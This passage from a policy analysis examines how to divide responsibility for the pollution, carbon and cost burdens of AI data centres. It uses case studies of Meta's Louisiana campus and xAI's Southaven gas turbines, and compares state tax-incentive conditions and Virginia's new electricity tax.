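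The inspector's certificate excuses the driver for the faulty brakes, because it was a good reason to think they worked, but it doesn't excuse the speed. Similarly, official approval may excuse a firm for what the government approved, for as long as the firm had good reason to trust the approval.

### Four rules for dividing the bill

- **Contribution:** each party pays according to how much of the harm it caused. The polluter-pays principle is a rule of this kind.
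- **Benefit:** each party pays according to how much it gained from the activity that did the harm.
- **Ability to pay:** those who can best afford it pay most.
- **Power to fix:** those best placed to stop or repair the harm bear the cost of doing so.

The contribution rule has trouble with joint causes. If a campus would not have come without a tax exemption, the local pollution required both the state's decision to grant the exemption and the firm's decision to build. In that sense each caused all of the pollution, so the rule cannot divide the bill between them. The benefit rule can charge people, such as a café owner who sells more lunches to construction workers, for gains they never asked for. The power-to-fix rule can reward a firm for giving up control. A company that lets its landlord choose the electricity supplier could say that only the landlord can reduce the emissions.

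In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) and *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), the philosopher David Miller argues that no single rule can settle who should help people in a bad situation, a duty he calls remedial responsibility. A party may be linked to the problem because it caused the harm, deserves blame for it, benefits from it, is able to help or belongs to the same community as the victims. The party with the strongest links should act. In an emergency, the most capable party may have to act first and recover the cost from others later. The main objection is that Miller gives no scale for comparing the links. If a state caused more of the harm and a firm gained more from it, two reasonable people could follow his method and reach opposite answers.

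Iris Marion Young was more interested in harm that many people produce together while obeying the law and following normal practice. Her main example was the clothing trade, in which shoppers, brands and factory owners all help to keep sweatshops going. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she argues that everyone who takes part shares a duty to work together to change the system, and that those with more power or privilege should do more. Her account fits data centres well, since the AI developer, the utility and the legislature may each be doing something ordinary. But Young deliberately separates this duty from blame for the past. Martha Nussbaum objects in the book's foreword that if people neglect the duty for years, it is hard to see why nobody should blame them. Young also doesn't explain how to divide a bill.

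Simon Caney comes closest to doing so. In *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005) and later papers, he argues that polluters should pay for climate change where they can, but that some are dead, some could not have known about the damage and some are too poor. He thinks the better off should cover what remains, especially if they got rich through activities that wronged others. One objection is that a wealthy company that had always used clean power would have to pay for other people's pollution. Caney answers that the alternatives are worse, because the cost would otherwise fall on the poor or the victims.

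### Meta's Hyperion campus

Hyperion is in Richland Parish, a rural part of north-east Louisiana with about 20,000 people. When construction began in 2024, Meta expected to spend $10 billion. By July 2026 the plan had grown from just over 2 gigawatts to 5, at a cost of more than $50 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

Meta's representatives told state officials that they liked the site but that the project was a "non-starter" without a sales tax exemption for servers, according to *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center* (2025). Alabama, Arkansas, Mississippi and Texas already had similar incentives, but Louisiana did not. In 2024 its legislature passed Act 730. According to Louisiana Economic Development, the state's development agency, the act exempts data-centre equipment and software from state and local sales tax for an initial 20 years. A data centre qualifies if the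 firm builds it before 2029.

Sherwood News, a financial news site, estimated the widely reported saving of $3.3 billion. Angelo (2026), in *Meta's $10 billion Louisiana data center is getting $3.3 billion*, explains that Sherwood applied a combined tax rate of 9.56% to about $35 billion of AI chips. This covers only one round of purchases. If Meta replaced the chips every five years, it would save about $670 million a year, or more than $13 billion over the 20-year term at constant prices. Expansion to 5 gigawatts would add to the total, so $3.3 billion is probably too low for the whole term.

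Entergy Louisiana, the local utility, is building three gas plants for the campus, with a combined capacity of about 2,260 MW and an estimated cost of $3.2 billion. The state's Public Service Commission approved them by four votes to one in August 2025. If the plants run at 70% of capacity and emit 0.40 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, they will release about 5.5 million tonnes a year. At $190 a tonne, that is about $1.05 billion of damage a year, considerably more than the yearly tax saving. Meta has also agreed to support 1,500 MW of new solar power in Louisiana, but this would generate less than a quarter as much electricity as the gas plants.

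TechRadar's *Meta to receive over $3 billion in tax breaks* reports that the number of gas plants the campus needs has since tripled. The 2025 approval covers only the first three.

Meta's 15-year contract with Entergy requires it to cover the cost of the three plants during that time and to pay Entergy if it ends the contract early. But a gas plant usually lasts 30 years or more. If Entergy recovers the $3.2 billion evenly over 30 years, $1.6 billion will remain when the contract ends. If Meta then leaves and nobody else needs the power, the remaining cost could come to about $1,450 for each of Entergy's roughly 1.1 million Louisiana customers. This is a worst case, since Meta may renew and other customers may want the capacity. Entergy's customers are also sharing the roughly $550 million cost of a transmission line.

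Meta has kept its own commitment to the site fairly short. In October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of a joint venture that owns the campus. Meta leases the campus back for an initial four years, with options to extend, and has promised to pay the investors if it leaves and the campus has lost too much value.

### Applying the rules to Hyperion

Act 730 looks like a strong contribution by the state, because Louisiana wrote it after Meta asked for it. Meta had a reason to exaggerate how much it needed the exemption, but its claim is more believable here than in most cases, since four other southern states could offer one too. Without Act 730, Meta would probably have built in one of those states, quite possibly also on gas power, so the exemption may have added little to the world's emissions. The contribution rule would assign most of the carbon damage to Meta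 and Entergy, and a large part of any local damage to the state.

Under the benefit rule, Meta would pay most of both. Cleanview, an energy-data firm quoted in Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, estimates that AI data centres can bring in $10 million to $12 million in revenue per megawatt each year. At that rate, even a 2-gigawatt campus would bring in at least $20 billion a year. Much of that would go on chips and power, but Louisiana's gains still look small beside it. Angelo reports that Meta expects more than 5,000 construction workers at the peak and more than 500 permanent jobs, and has committed over $300 million to local infrastructure.

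Meta is also much better able to pay. Its profit in 2024 was about $62 billion, so $1.05 billion of carbon damage would be less than 2% of that. The reported tax saving alone would fund Louisiana's state police for more than seven years.

Several parties can reduce the harm. Meta can use less electricity or pay for more clean power. Entergy decides how to run the plants, and the commission can set stricter terms for any further plants. The commission receives none of the tax and has no money of its own, so under this rule it has a duty to act but is poorly placed to pay for damage.

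Entergy's ordinary customers should pay nothing under any of the four rules. They did not bring Hyperion to Louisiana, most of them gain little from it, Meta is far richer, and they have no say in the contract. Yet they may have to pay for the plants after the fifteenth year. A contract lasting as long as the plants would have removed most of that risk, and the commission could have required one before approving them.

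### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI opened its first large data centre, Colossus 1, in a former appliance factory in South Memphis in 2024. Colossus 2, where it now trains its chatbot Grok, is a few miles away in the Whitehaven neighbourhood. Its electricity comes mainly from a gas plant in Southaven that belongs to an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech. xAI is also converting a warehouse in Southaven into a third data centre, Macrohardrr. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in early 2026.

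Memphis often cuts a new employer's property tax by up to 75% for a set term, but the city's mayor says xAI did not ask for such a deal. The company paid about $12.5 million in county property tax for 2025, and The Daily Memphian's *Tax revenue from xAI projected to double* reports that the county expects almost $28 million once Colossus 2 is on its tax rolls. But the same paper's *Here's what xAI will pay in property taxes* found that the bill was much lower than xAI's reported $12 billion investment would suggest, and compared the difference to an informal tax break.

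Sales tax also matters. Tennessee exempts equipment at large data centres from it, and a site like Colossus would probably qualify. If 68% of the $12 billion went on equipment, as in Virginia, Tennessee's 7% tax on it would be about $570 million. No public record shows whether xAI has claimed the exemption, so this is a rough estimate of what it could be worth.

Mississippi has been more open about the kinds of tax relief it gives, but not about their value. The Office of Governor Reeves' *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026) announced a sales and use tax exemption for Macrohardrr and agreements that let xAI pay the city and county a fee in place of normal property tax. The Associated Press reported in Newsday that the state is also waiving corporate income and franchise taxes, and that its development agency did not immediately say how much revenue the state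 would lose. By the same rough method, sales tax at 7% on equipment for a $20 billion project would be about $950 million.

The head of the agency told the Magnolia Tribune that xAI had asked for no special treatment and was using incentives "already on the books". To qualify, a firm needs to invest only $20 million and create 20 jobs, and the sales tax relief lasts ten years, according to News From The States. An agenda of the Mississippi Development Authority also lists a data-centre agreement with MZX Tech, so the state's support may extend to the company that owns the gas plant.

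### The dispute over the turbines

In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that trailer-mounted turbines would not need air permits if each stayed for less than 12 months. xAI installed 27 of them in Southaven between August and December, with a total capacity of at least 495 MW, according to the *Complaint* (2026) by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026. It argues that the turbines stand on concrete pads, work only when stationary and together form a major power plant, and that such a plant needs a permit and the best available pollution controls under the federal Clean Air Act.

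Scientific American reports that the regulator's count of turbines then rose from 46 in May to 60 in June and 69 in July, with a total capacity of about 1,775 MW. In March the state had approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of about 1,200 MW. Community groups have appealed the permit. On 30 July, just before the first temporary turbines reached the 12-month limit, the state agreed that 13 of them could keep running until the end of the year and that the newest turbines could stay until July 2027.

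The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case, arguing that cutting power to Colossus 2 would threaten national security. The court refused on 19 October. On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Brown held that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the regulator's view does not bind the court. The ruling lets the case proceed but does not decide whether xAI broke the law.

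### How much pollution there is

The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. Actual emissions may be well below these figures. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports an alleged total of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides for the larger fleet.

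The permanent plant should be much cleaner for its size. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), which represents the NAACP, commissioned a study that put the plant's direct emissions of fine particles at nearly 20 tons a year, plus hundreds of tons of gases that form more particles downwind. The direct emissions are a ninth of the NAACP's figure for the first 27 temporary turbines, though the plant has more than twice their capacity. Different methods may explain part of the gap, but pollution controls probably explain much of it, which suggests that the missing permits made a large difference.

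The study found that the permanent turbines could raise fine particle levels by 0.5 micrograms per cubic metre in some neighbourhoods. At the rates used in the EPA's COBRA model, this would increase the death rate there by about 0.3% to 0.55%. According to the NAACP, the study estimates total health damage at $30 million to $44 million a year. The plaintiffs' lawyers paid for the study, which is a reason for caution, but its numbers are in line with the results of similar models elsewhere.

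Air-quality measurements are harder to interpret. Monitors at one home near the plant recorded fine-particle levels above the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time over four months, but they could not show where the particles came from. Satellite data showed a 3% rise in nitrogen dioxide around Colossus 1 after xAI arrived, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, but a simple before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as traffic or weather.

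Noise is easier to trace. An acoustics firm found that low-frequency sound from the Southaven plant could be 4 to 16 times as loud as the background noise in a quiet suburb. Residents have filed a separate class action over lost sleep and falling property values.

### Applying the rules to xAI

xAI contributed most to the pollution in Southaven, because it chose the turbines, installed them near homes and runs them through its own subsidiary. Mississippi's tax exemption probably contributed little. The first turbines served a data centre in Tennessee, and xAI's priority was to get electricity faster than the grid could supply it. The regulator's letter mattered more, since it let the company start without waiting for a permit. Mississippi therefore contributed mainly through its environmental regulator, whereas Louisiana contributed through its tax law and its utility commission.

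xAI can fairly say that it relied on the letter for its first turbines. But in January 2026 the EPA said that temporary turbines above federal emission thresholds might still need permits, and xAI added 42 more after that. The company had also been warned in Memphis, where the Southern Environmental Law Center gave notice in June 2025 that it would sue over unpermitted turbines at Colossus 1, and xAI removed them. The regulator deserves blame for tolerating the growing fleet in Southaven, but that does not reduce xAI's share of the blame for the turbines it added in 2026.

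Under the benefit rule, xAI again bears the most responsibility, but its customers must pay a share too. Anthropic, a rival AI developer, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing at Colossus 1 and 2. Local governments also benefit. Southaven's mayor expected about $60 million of extra revenue for the city, county and schools. That is more than the estimated health damage from the permanent turbines, so in principle those governments could compensate everyone harmed and still have money left. However, many of the people who breathe the exhaust live in Memphis, outside their territory.

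A Memphis ordinance already sets aside 25% of the property tax from xAI's facilities, up to $100 million, for projects in neighbourhoods within five miles of two of the company's sites, but only 1% is for environmental work.

xAI's owner is the best able to pay, having raised $75 billion when it sold shares to the public in June. The maximum civil penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court treated the whole plant as one violation, a year of it would cost at most $45 million, a little more than Anthropic pays for one day of computing. If it counted each of the first 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. Either way, nearly all of the money would go to the federal government and not to the neighbours, who would have to rely on the class action for compensation.

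xAI also has most of the power to fix the problem, since it could fit catalytic filters to the larger temporary turbines or switch them off. According to the NAACP, only the smaller ones have such filters. The state regulator can refuse to let unpermitted turbines run, and the federal court can order xAI to stop them. Southaven has much less power over the exhaust, although zoning gave it some control over the site. Memphis has almost no power over the exhaust, even though it taxes the data centre that uses the electricity.

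Nonbinding promises have further weakened the city's position. xAI promised Memphis a plant to recycle wastewater for cooling, but paused construction partway through. Officials had never secured a binding agreement, and the city attorney acknowledged that Memphis was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership".

### Where the rules agree and conflict

| | Hyperion | xAI's Southaven plant |
|---|---|---|
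| Contribution | Meta and Entergy for carbon, with a large share of local harm for Louisiana | Mostly xAI, with a share for Mississippi's regulator |
| Benefit | Mostly Meta | xAI and its customers, then local governments |
| Ability to pay | Meta | SpaceX, as xAI's owner |
| Power to fix | Meta, Entergy and the utility commission | xAI, the state regulator and the federal court |
| Who bears the cost now | People harmed by climate change, and perhaps Entergy's customers after 15 years | People living near and downwind of the plant |

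All four rules assign the firm a large share of responsibility in both projects, and none supports leaving the burden on the people who bear it now. The agreement among the rules is stronger for xAI because xAI itself controls the power plant, while Meta buys its power from a utility regulated by a state commission.

The rules conflict most over the governments' responsibility. Louisiana's share of the local costs is large under the contribution rule and small under the benefit rule, and Miller's theory gives no way to choose a figure between them. In Southaven, the benefit rule assigns responsibility to the city, which gains revenue, while the power-to-fix rule assigns it to the state, whose regulator controls the permits. Since the people harmed would pay part of any bill to either state, it makes more sense to hold both governments to their duty to remedy the harm.

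The two cases differ mainly in the role of the tax exemption and the ownership of the power plants. Louisiana had no exemption until Meta asked for one, while Mississippi's already existed and had little to do with the first turbines. If evidence emerged that Meta would have built in Richland Parish anyway, Louisiana's share under the contribution rule would fall sharply, though the state would then have given up billions of dollars for nothing. Other electricity customers will not have to pay for xAI's turbines if the company leaves, because no utility built them.

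The lawsuit could settle part of xAI's liability without any of these rules. If the court finds that xAI broke the Clean Air Act, the company will owe whatever penalties the court sets, however much Mississippi encouraged it. But the 41 permanent turbines have a permit, so unless the appeal succeeds, their estimated $30 million to $44 million a year in health damage will be lawful.

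## Attaching environmental conditions to tax incentives

An environmental condition is an environmental requirement that a firm must meet to receive or keep a tax incentive. For example, Mississippi's sales tax relief for xAI depends on investment and jobs, but the state could also have required the company to fit filters to its turbines before it could buy servers tax-free.

An environmental condition on a tax incentive leaves the firm a choice that a general regulation does not. If a law bans dirty diesel generators, every operator has to obey it, with or without tax relief. If cleaner generators are only a condition of a sales tax exemption, an operator can install dirty ones and pay sales tax on its servers. A pollution tax also leaves a choice, but the operator pays for each tonne of exhaust, so even a small improvement saves some money, whereas most conditions give no relief unless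 they are fully met.

### Leverage over most of an industry

About 90% of Virginia's data-centre industry, measured in megawatts, uses the sales tax exemption. JLARC pointed out in 2024 that the legislature could therefore influence most of the industry by changing the exemption's terms. Its staff suggested that the legislature could require companies to certify to ISO 50001, an international standard for managing energy use, or ISO 14001, a similar standard for environmental management. It could also require new sites in Northern Virginia to use cleaner generators than the usual diesel models, and require firms building near homes to model the noise first and give the results to the local government.

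JLARC also said that conditions would probably make the exemption harder to use and administer, and could make it less effective at attracting investment. It said energy measures would reduce the industry's energy demand only marginally.

The legislature could instead impose the same requirements on every data centre by law. JLARC objected that some operators might shut down or break the law. That seems a weak reason to prefer conditions, because an operator who finds a requirement too expensive to meet would also refuse it as a condition, pay the sales tax and go on polluting. A better reason is that a state can reduce pollution from power plants outside its borders by refusing tax relief to data centres that don't buy clean power.

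Repeal would end this leverage as well as the cost of the exemption, but the state could still regulate and tax data centres. If the but-for share is 30%, repeal would raise an average of $25.2 million a year for each campus like the example, which the state could spend on clean power or filters itself. Leverage is therefore a good argument for adding conditions to an exemption that a state will keep anyway, but a weaker argument for keeping the exemption.

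### What $36 million a year can buy

The owner of the example campus saves $36 million a year in sales tax. A condition that costs more than that to meet will not work, because the owner would do better to pay the tax. This limit is about $41 per MWh of electricity, or $117 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

The campus's assumed carbon damage is $58 million a year, well above the limit, but a condition might still eliminate all of it. Damage is what the emissions cost other people. The owner's decision depends on what it costs to avoid the emissions, which could be much less or much more. Suppose the condition is to run entirely on new clean power:

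| Extra price of clean power | Cost to the owner | Carbon damage avoided | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 per MWh | 13 | 58 | Buys clean power and keeps the exemption |
| $50 per MWh | 44 | 58 | Pays the sales tax and keeps polluting |
| $75 per MWh | 66 | 58 | Pays the sales tax and keeps polluting |

*Invented prices; amounts in $ million a year. The table assumes that the clean power cancels all of the campus's emissions.*

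If clean power costs an extra $50 per MWh, buying it costs $14 million less than the damage it avoids, but the exemption is too small to persuade the owner to buy it. A carbon tax of $190 a tonne would persuade the owner, because it would add about $67 per MWh to the price of the campus's ordinary electricity. If clean power costs an extra $75 per MWh, it costs more than the carbon damage it avoids, so only avoiding the other harm from power plants could justify it.

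The limit is lower still if a neighbouring state offers the same exemption without conditions. A firm will then accept a condition only if it costs less than both the tax relief and the extra cost of building in the neighbouring state. In the earlier example of three firms choosing between two states, building in the state rather than its neighbour saved $60 million a year for campus A and $20 million for campus B, leaving sales tax aside. Both firms would accept a condition that costs $15 million a year. At $25 million, only campus A's firm would accept, and campus B would be built in the neighbouring state, where the grid may be dirtier.

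The firm gets its tax relief when it buys the servers, but it must pay for clean power every year. Once it has saved $180 million on a round of equipment, the state has little hold over it until the next round, unless the incentive includes a clawback, a rule that makes the firm repay the incentive if it breaks its commitments.

### What the rules require

| Scheme | Energy or building requirement | Water requirement |
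|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Carbon neutrality or a green certificate within two years of opening | None |
| Minnesota, from 2025 | Green certificate within three years of opening | Stricter permitting |
| Michigan, as enacted in 2024 | 90% clean electricity within six years | Municipal water supply |
| Brazil, as issued in 2025 | All electricity from clean or renewable sources | At most 0.05 litres per kilowatt-hour |

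Illinois accepts seven named certificates or a state-approved equivalent, according to the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *Data Center Investment Program 2025 Annual Report*. One of the seven, ISO 50001, requires a firm to measure its energy use and keep improving how it manages that use, but sets no maximum for energy or emissions. The example campus could therefore meet the Illinois condition while its electricity caused 307,000 tonnes of emissions a year.

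Minnesota relies on similar certificates. The Green Building Initiative's *Minnesota reinforces commitment to sustainable data center growth* (2025) welcomed the requirement, though the organisation runs Green Globes, one of the accepted certificates, and so gains from it. The same 2025 law ended the tax exemption for data centres' electricity. Ending the exemption was probably more useful, because it had made it cheaper to use more power.

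Michigan's law regulates the power supply itself, but this condition partly repeats a separate state requirement that utilities reach 80% clean power by 2035 and 100% by 2040. Using municipal water keeps a data centre from draining the aquifer through its own wells, but doesn't limit how much water it takes from the town.

Brazil's Redata scheme has the strictest terms. It suspends federal taxes on data-centre equipment, and a company that breaks its commitments must pay the suspended tax. Under the scheme's water limit of 0.05 litres per kilowatt-hour, the example campus could use about 12 million gallons a year on site, compared with 86 million at the average US rate. The clean-electricity rule is less demanding than it looks, because most of Brazil's power already comes from dams, wind and sun, and a contract with an existing dam adds no new supply.

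President Lula created Redata in September 2025 by provisional measure, which takes effect at once but lapses after 120 days, not counting the congressional recess, unless Congress turns it into law. Without permanent legislation, the measure could not last beyond February 2026, so a firm planning a 20-year site could not rely on it.

### Who checks, and what happens on failure

Illinois has published one of its contracts, the Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *Data Centers Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). The March agreement with CyrusOne, a data-centre landlord, covers a site in Sangamon County. CyrusOne gets up to 20 years of tax exemption if it invests at least $500 million together with its tenants, creates 25 jobs, and either proves carbon neutrality or obtains a green certificate.

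The contract is much more precise about jobs than about carbon. It defines a full-time employee in detail, down to how to count sick leave, but its definitions do not include "carbon neutral". The deadline is also unclear. CyrusOne must prove that it meets the environmental condition within two years of the site entering service, but the contract counts a site as in service only once it has met the contract's conditions, including this one. Read literally, this might mean that the two years do not begin until the environmental condition has already been met. A separate clause sets a final date of 4 March 2031.

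Checks on jobs and investment are also stricter than checks on the environmental condition. Under rules published by the Illinois General Assembly, an independent accounting firm must attest that the company has made the investment, hired the workers and signed a labour agreement. The company itself sends the department proof that it has met the environmental condition.

Illinois law requires every agreement to include repayment terms for missed investment and job targets, and each agreement can set others. CyrusOne may also have to repay the tax it avoided if it stops operating in the first five years. A company without a green certificate also risks losing the exemption at renewal, because the state grants it for five years at a time and renews it only for companies that comply with their agreements.

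There is little evidence of how well this works. By the end of 2025, Illinois had approved 34 of 35 applications, but the department's annual report does not give the number of sites that have obtained a certificate or mention any repayments. Some deadlines are still to come, and a company that signed in 2020 could have until 2027 if its site opened late. The lack of reported failures may mean that firms comply easily, that their deadlines have not passed or that the state does not publish the results.

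The Texas audits show that a state can find breaches and demand repayment, but most of those breaches concerned jobs.

A severe clawback can also be hard to enforce. Suppose a state requires the example campus to run on 90% clean power, but the campus reaches only 85%, a shortfall of 43,800 MWh in one year. If the state reclaims all $180 million of tax relief on that round of equipment, the owner pays about $4,100 per missing MWh. Officials who want to keep the campus would probably look for an excuse not to impose such a penalty. They could more easily enforce a rule that takes away a ninetieth of the year's relief, or $400,000, for each missing percentage point. The owner would then lose $2 million, or about $46 per missing MWh, and would have a reason to buy more clean power if it cost less than that.

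### Virginia taxes electricity instead

Virginia came close to attaching environmental conditions to its tax exemption for data centres in 2026. The House of Delegates had proposed environmental standards, but its June budget removed them and created a commission instead (WTOP News, *New House budget strips environmental standards for data centers in Va*, 2026). Many Senate Democrats wanted to end the exemption and spend the money on social programmes (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, *Data center tax exemption changes still holding up Virginia budget*, 2026).

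The Senate then offered a compromise, a fee of $35 to $45 per kilowatt on data centres' diesel generators, with the rate depending partly on emission standards. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* reported that the fee would raise $1.2 billion in fiscal 2028. That is at least four times Han and colleagues' estimate of the health damage from the generators. The fee would have given operators a reason to buy cleaner generators, but not to run them less, since it depended on capacity. It also did not cover the power plants that cause most of the harm.

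On 22 June both chambers passed a budget that kept the exemption and taxed electricity, according to Andrews (2026), in *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger's desk*. The text of the law, the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), sets the rate at $0.011 per kilowatt-hour, or $11 per MWh, from July 2026 to June 2028. (Robinson, in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*, gives the rate as $0.11, which is ten times too high.)

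The tax covers all the electricity a data centre uses, including power it generates itself. A tax on utility power alone would have rewarded firms for installing their own gas turbines. If several firms share a site, whoever is responsible for the utility account owes the tax on utility power. The tax also applies to data centres that do not use the exemption, so a small operator may have to pay both sales tax on its servers and the new tax on its electricity.

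The owner of the example campus would pay about $9.6 million a year, just over a quarter of its savings from the sales tax exemption. The payment would raise the cost of electricity by about 12%.

*Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) describes the tax as the first of its kind at state level, with "a bit of a catch". The catch could be that the state still gives up far more through the exemption than the tax can raise, that the tax lasts only two years, or that the state can keep no more than $600 million a year. The state must refund anything above that amount, minus its administrative costs, to the operators in proportion to what they paid.

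At $11 per MWh, the state reaches the $600 million limit when data centres use 54.5 TWh in a year. At Muller's figure for 2025, 46 TWh, it would collect about $506 million, so consumption would have to grow by nearly a fifth before the limit has any effect. Beyond that point, the net tax rate falls as consumption rises. If data centres used 80 TWh, the state would collect $880 million and refund $280 million, reducing the net rate to $7.50 per MWh. The owner of the example campus would get back about $3 million of its $9.6 million.

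Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warned that the new revenue, which helps to lower insurance rates for 200,000 Virginians, could give the state a financial interest in having more data centres. The tax's $600 million limit reduces this risk, because once the state is collecting that much, further growth brings in no more revenue from the tax unless legislators raise the limit.

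### Does Virginia's tax price pollution?

Faivre and Cen distinguish three purposes for taxes on AI: discouraging harm, redistributing its costs and gains, and paying for oversight. Virginia's tax mainly raises revenue for the general budget, some of which may reach people who bear the costs of data centres. It does little to discourage pollution, since the rate is less than an eighth of Muller's estimate of $92 in damage per MWh.

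For example, the $6 million cooling equipment described earlier would still not be worth buying. With the tax, it would save the owner of the example campus about $4.6 million a year, up from $4.2 million.

The tax also gives the owner no reason to choose cleaner electricity, since the rate is the same for every source. A tax based on the emissions from each site's power supply would give the owner a reason to do so, though the state would have to decide how to count clean-power contracts.

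Virginia could still change its policy. The legislature asked a joint subcommittee to study the exemption and other ways to raise revenue from the industry, and to make recommendations by 15 December 2026 (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). Some state senators have said they will keep trying to repeal the exemption.

### Washington's plan to repeal and regulate

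Washington State considered a clean-power condition before choosing a different approach. In 2025 a workgroup appointed by Governor Bob Ferguson drafted a proposal to require data centres using the state's tax exemption to help add clean energy capacity, for example by building some themselves. The draft, published by the Washington Department of Revenue (2025), would also have extended the exemption to every county.

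Nickelsburg (2025) reports in *Should Washington's data centers generate their own clean energy* that the idea was the only one of nine draft recommendations that the workgroup dropped. Zachariah Baker of the NW Energy Coalition, an environmental group, supported the condition but voted against the recommendation because it would have extended the tax break. His concern was reasonable, because even if a condition makes each data centre cleaner, total pollution can still rise if the larger exemption attracts enough new ones.

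On 30 November 2026 Washington Governor Ferguson proposed ending the state's last tax exemption for new data centres and regulating all large ones. The Governor's Office expects the repeal to raise more than $25 million a year (*Governor Ferguson announces plan to end data center tax breaks*, 2026). Developers would have to pay for the power they use without raising costs for existing customers. Robinson reports that they would also have to meet strict water standards, contribute to the state's clean-energy goals and publish their energy and water use. Public agencies could no longer sign nondisclosure agreements about data-centre projects.

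This combination largely answers the argument that repeal gives up leverage, because the rules would apply whether or not a firm receives tax relief. Washington may also have little leverage to lose. If the exemption saves the whole industry only about $25 million a year, less than the example campus alone would save at a 6% tax rate, firms will not accept expensive conditions in exchange for it.

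The exemptions may be worth more than the state's estimate suggests. A report by Front and Centered, an environmental justice group, found almost $200 million of tax breaks for 2025, but the state expects to gain about $75 million a year from ending the last exemption and the one for replacement equipment that it repealed in April. *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that the governor's office did not answer a question about the gap.

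The promise to existing electricity customers is ambitious because it would have to cover market prices as well as power lines. Regulating on-site power could make more of a difference. Washington requires all electricity generation to be free of greenhouse gas emissions by 2045, but Nickelsburg reports that the law is less clear about data centres that build their own gas plants.

Legislators still have to approve the plan, and its sponsors had not finished the bill by early December. Sundberg reports that the bill resembles one that failed in the state Senate in 2026 after lobbying by Amazon, Microsoft and other technology companies. A coalition of more than 100 organisations says the proposals fall far short and wants a moratorium. Drew MacEwen, a Republican state senator, argues that repeal would make businesses feel unwelcome.

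### Annual or hourly clean power

A state that keeps its exemption and requires clean power has to decide over what period that power must match a data centre's use. Under most corporate contracts, the two are matched over a year. If the 400 MW solar farm described earlier runs at full output for six hours a day, it produces 2,400 MWh a day, exactly what the example campus uses, so the campus is 100% clean by annual matching. But the campus uses only 600 MWh during those six hours, so it is 25% clean by hourly matching.

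Batteries could store the 1,800 MWh left over each day. If they lost 15% of it, they would deliver 1,530 MWh at night and raise the hourly share to 89%. At a price of $200 per kilowatt-hour, a 15-year lifespan and a 7% interest rate, they would cost the owner about $34 million a year. That would take nearly all of the $36 million in tax relief before the owner paid anything extra for the solar power. Adding wind power would reduce the need for batteries, but a strict hourly rule could easily cost more than the exemption is worth.

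Annual matching is cheaper than hourly matching, but easier to satisfy with power that would have existed anyway. The US Treasury faced the same problem with its clean hydrogen tax credit. Its January 2025 rules generally require new clean power from the same region as the hydrogen plant, with annual matching until the end of 2029 and hourly matching from 2030. A data-centre condition could use the same timetable, which would give developers time to build wind farms and batteries. The requirement for new power matters from the start, under both annual and hourly matching.

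### Limits, expiry dates and public reports

A limit on tax relief protects the state's budget but also reduces its leverage. If the example campus could save at most $10 million a year, its owner would refuse any condition that cost more. A state that wants a limit may therefore do better to impose expensive requirements, such as air pollution controls, through regulation and attach cheaper ones, such as noise studies, to the exemption.

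Long agreements make it hard to correct weak conditions. Croke Fairchild's *Governor Pritzker Directs DCEO to Pause Data Center Investment Program Agreements* confirms that Illinois's pause leaves existing agreements in force. A company that signed in 2025 can so keep the lenient choice of certificates for up to 20 years. In Virginia, JLARC warned that withdrawing a promised extension from Amazon could lead to legal challenges. Shorter agreements would let a state tighten its terms for each new round of servers, but firms choosing a site could then count on less tax relief.

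Sources disagree about when Virginia's exemption expires. Justice and Shepherd reported that a 2025 law had extended it to 2050, but both Wingfield and Venable wrote in 2026 that it generally ends in 2035, with extensions to 2040 or 2050 for companies that make much larger commitments. If Wingfield and Venable are right, Virginia could add environmental conditions for most operators in 2035 without breaking any promises.

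Public reports would let people outside the government check whether conditions work. Illinois already publishes each company's name, promised investment, estimated tax benefit and jobs, which is more than most states do. The CyrusOne contract requires yearly reports on the same subjects, but its list of required contents omits electricity, water and emissions. Utilities already meter electricity and water, so reporting them would cost a company almost nothing.
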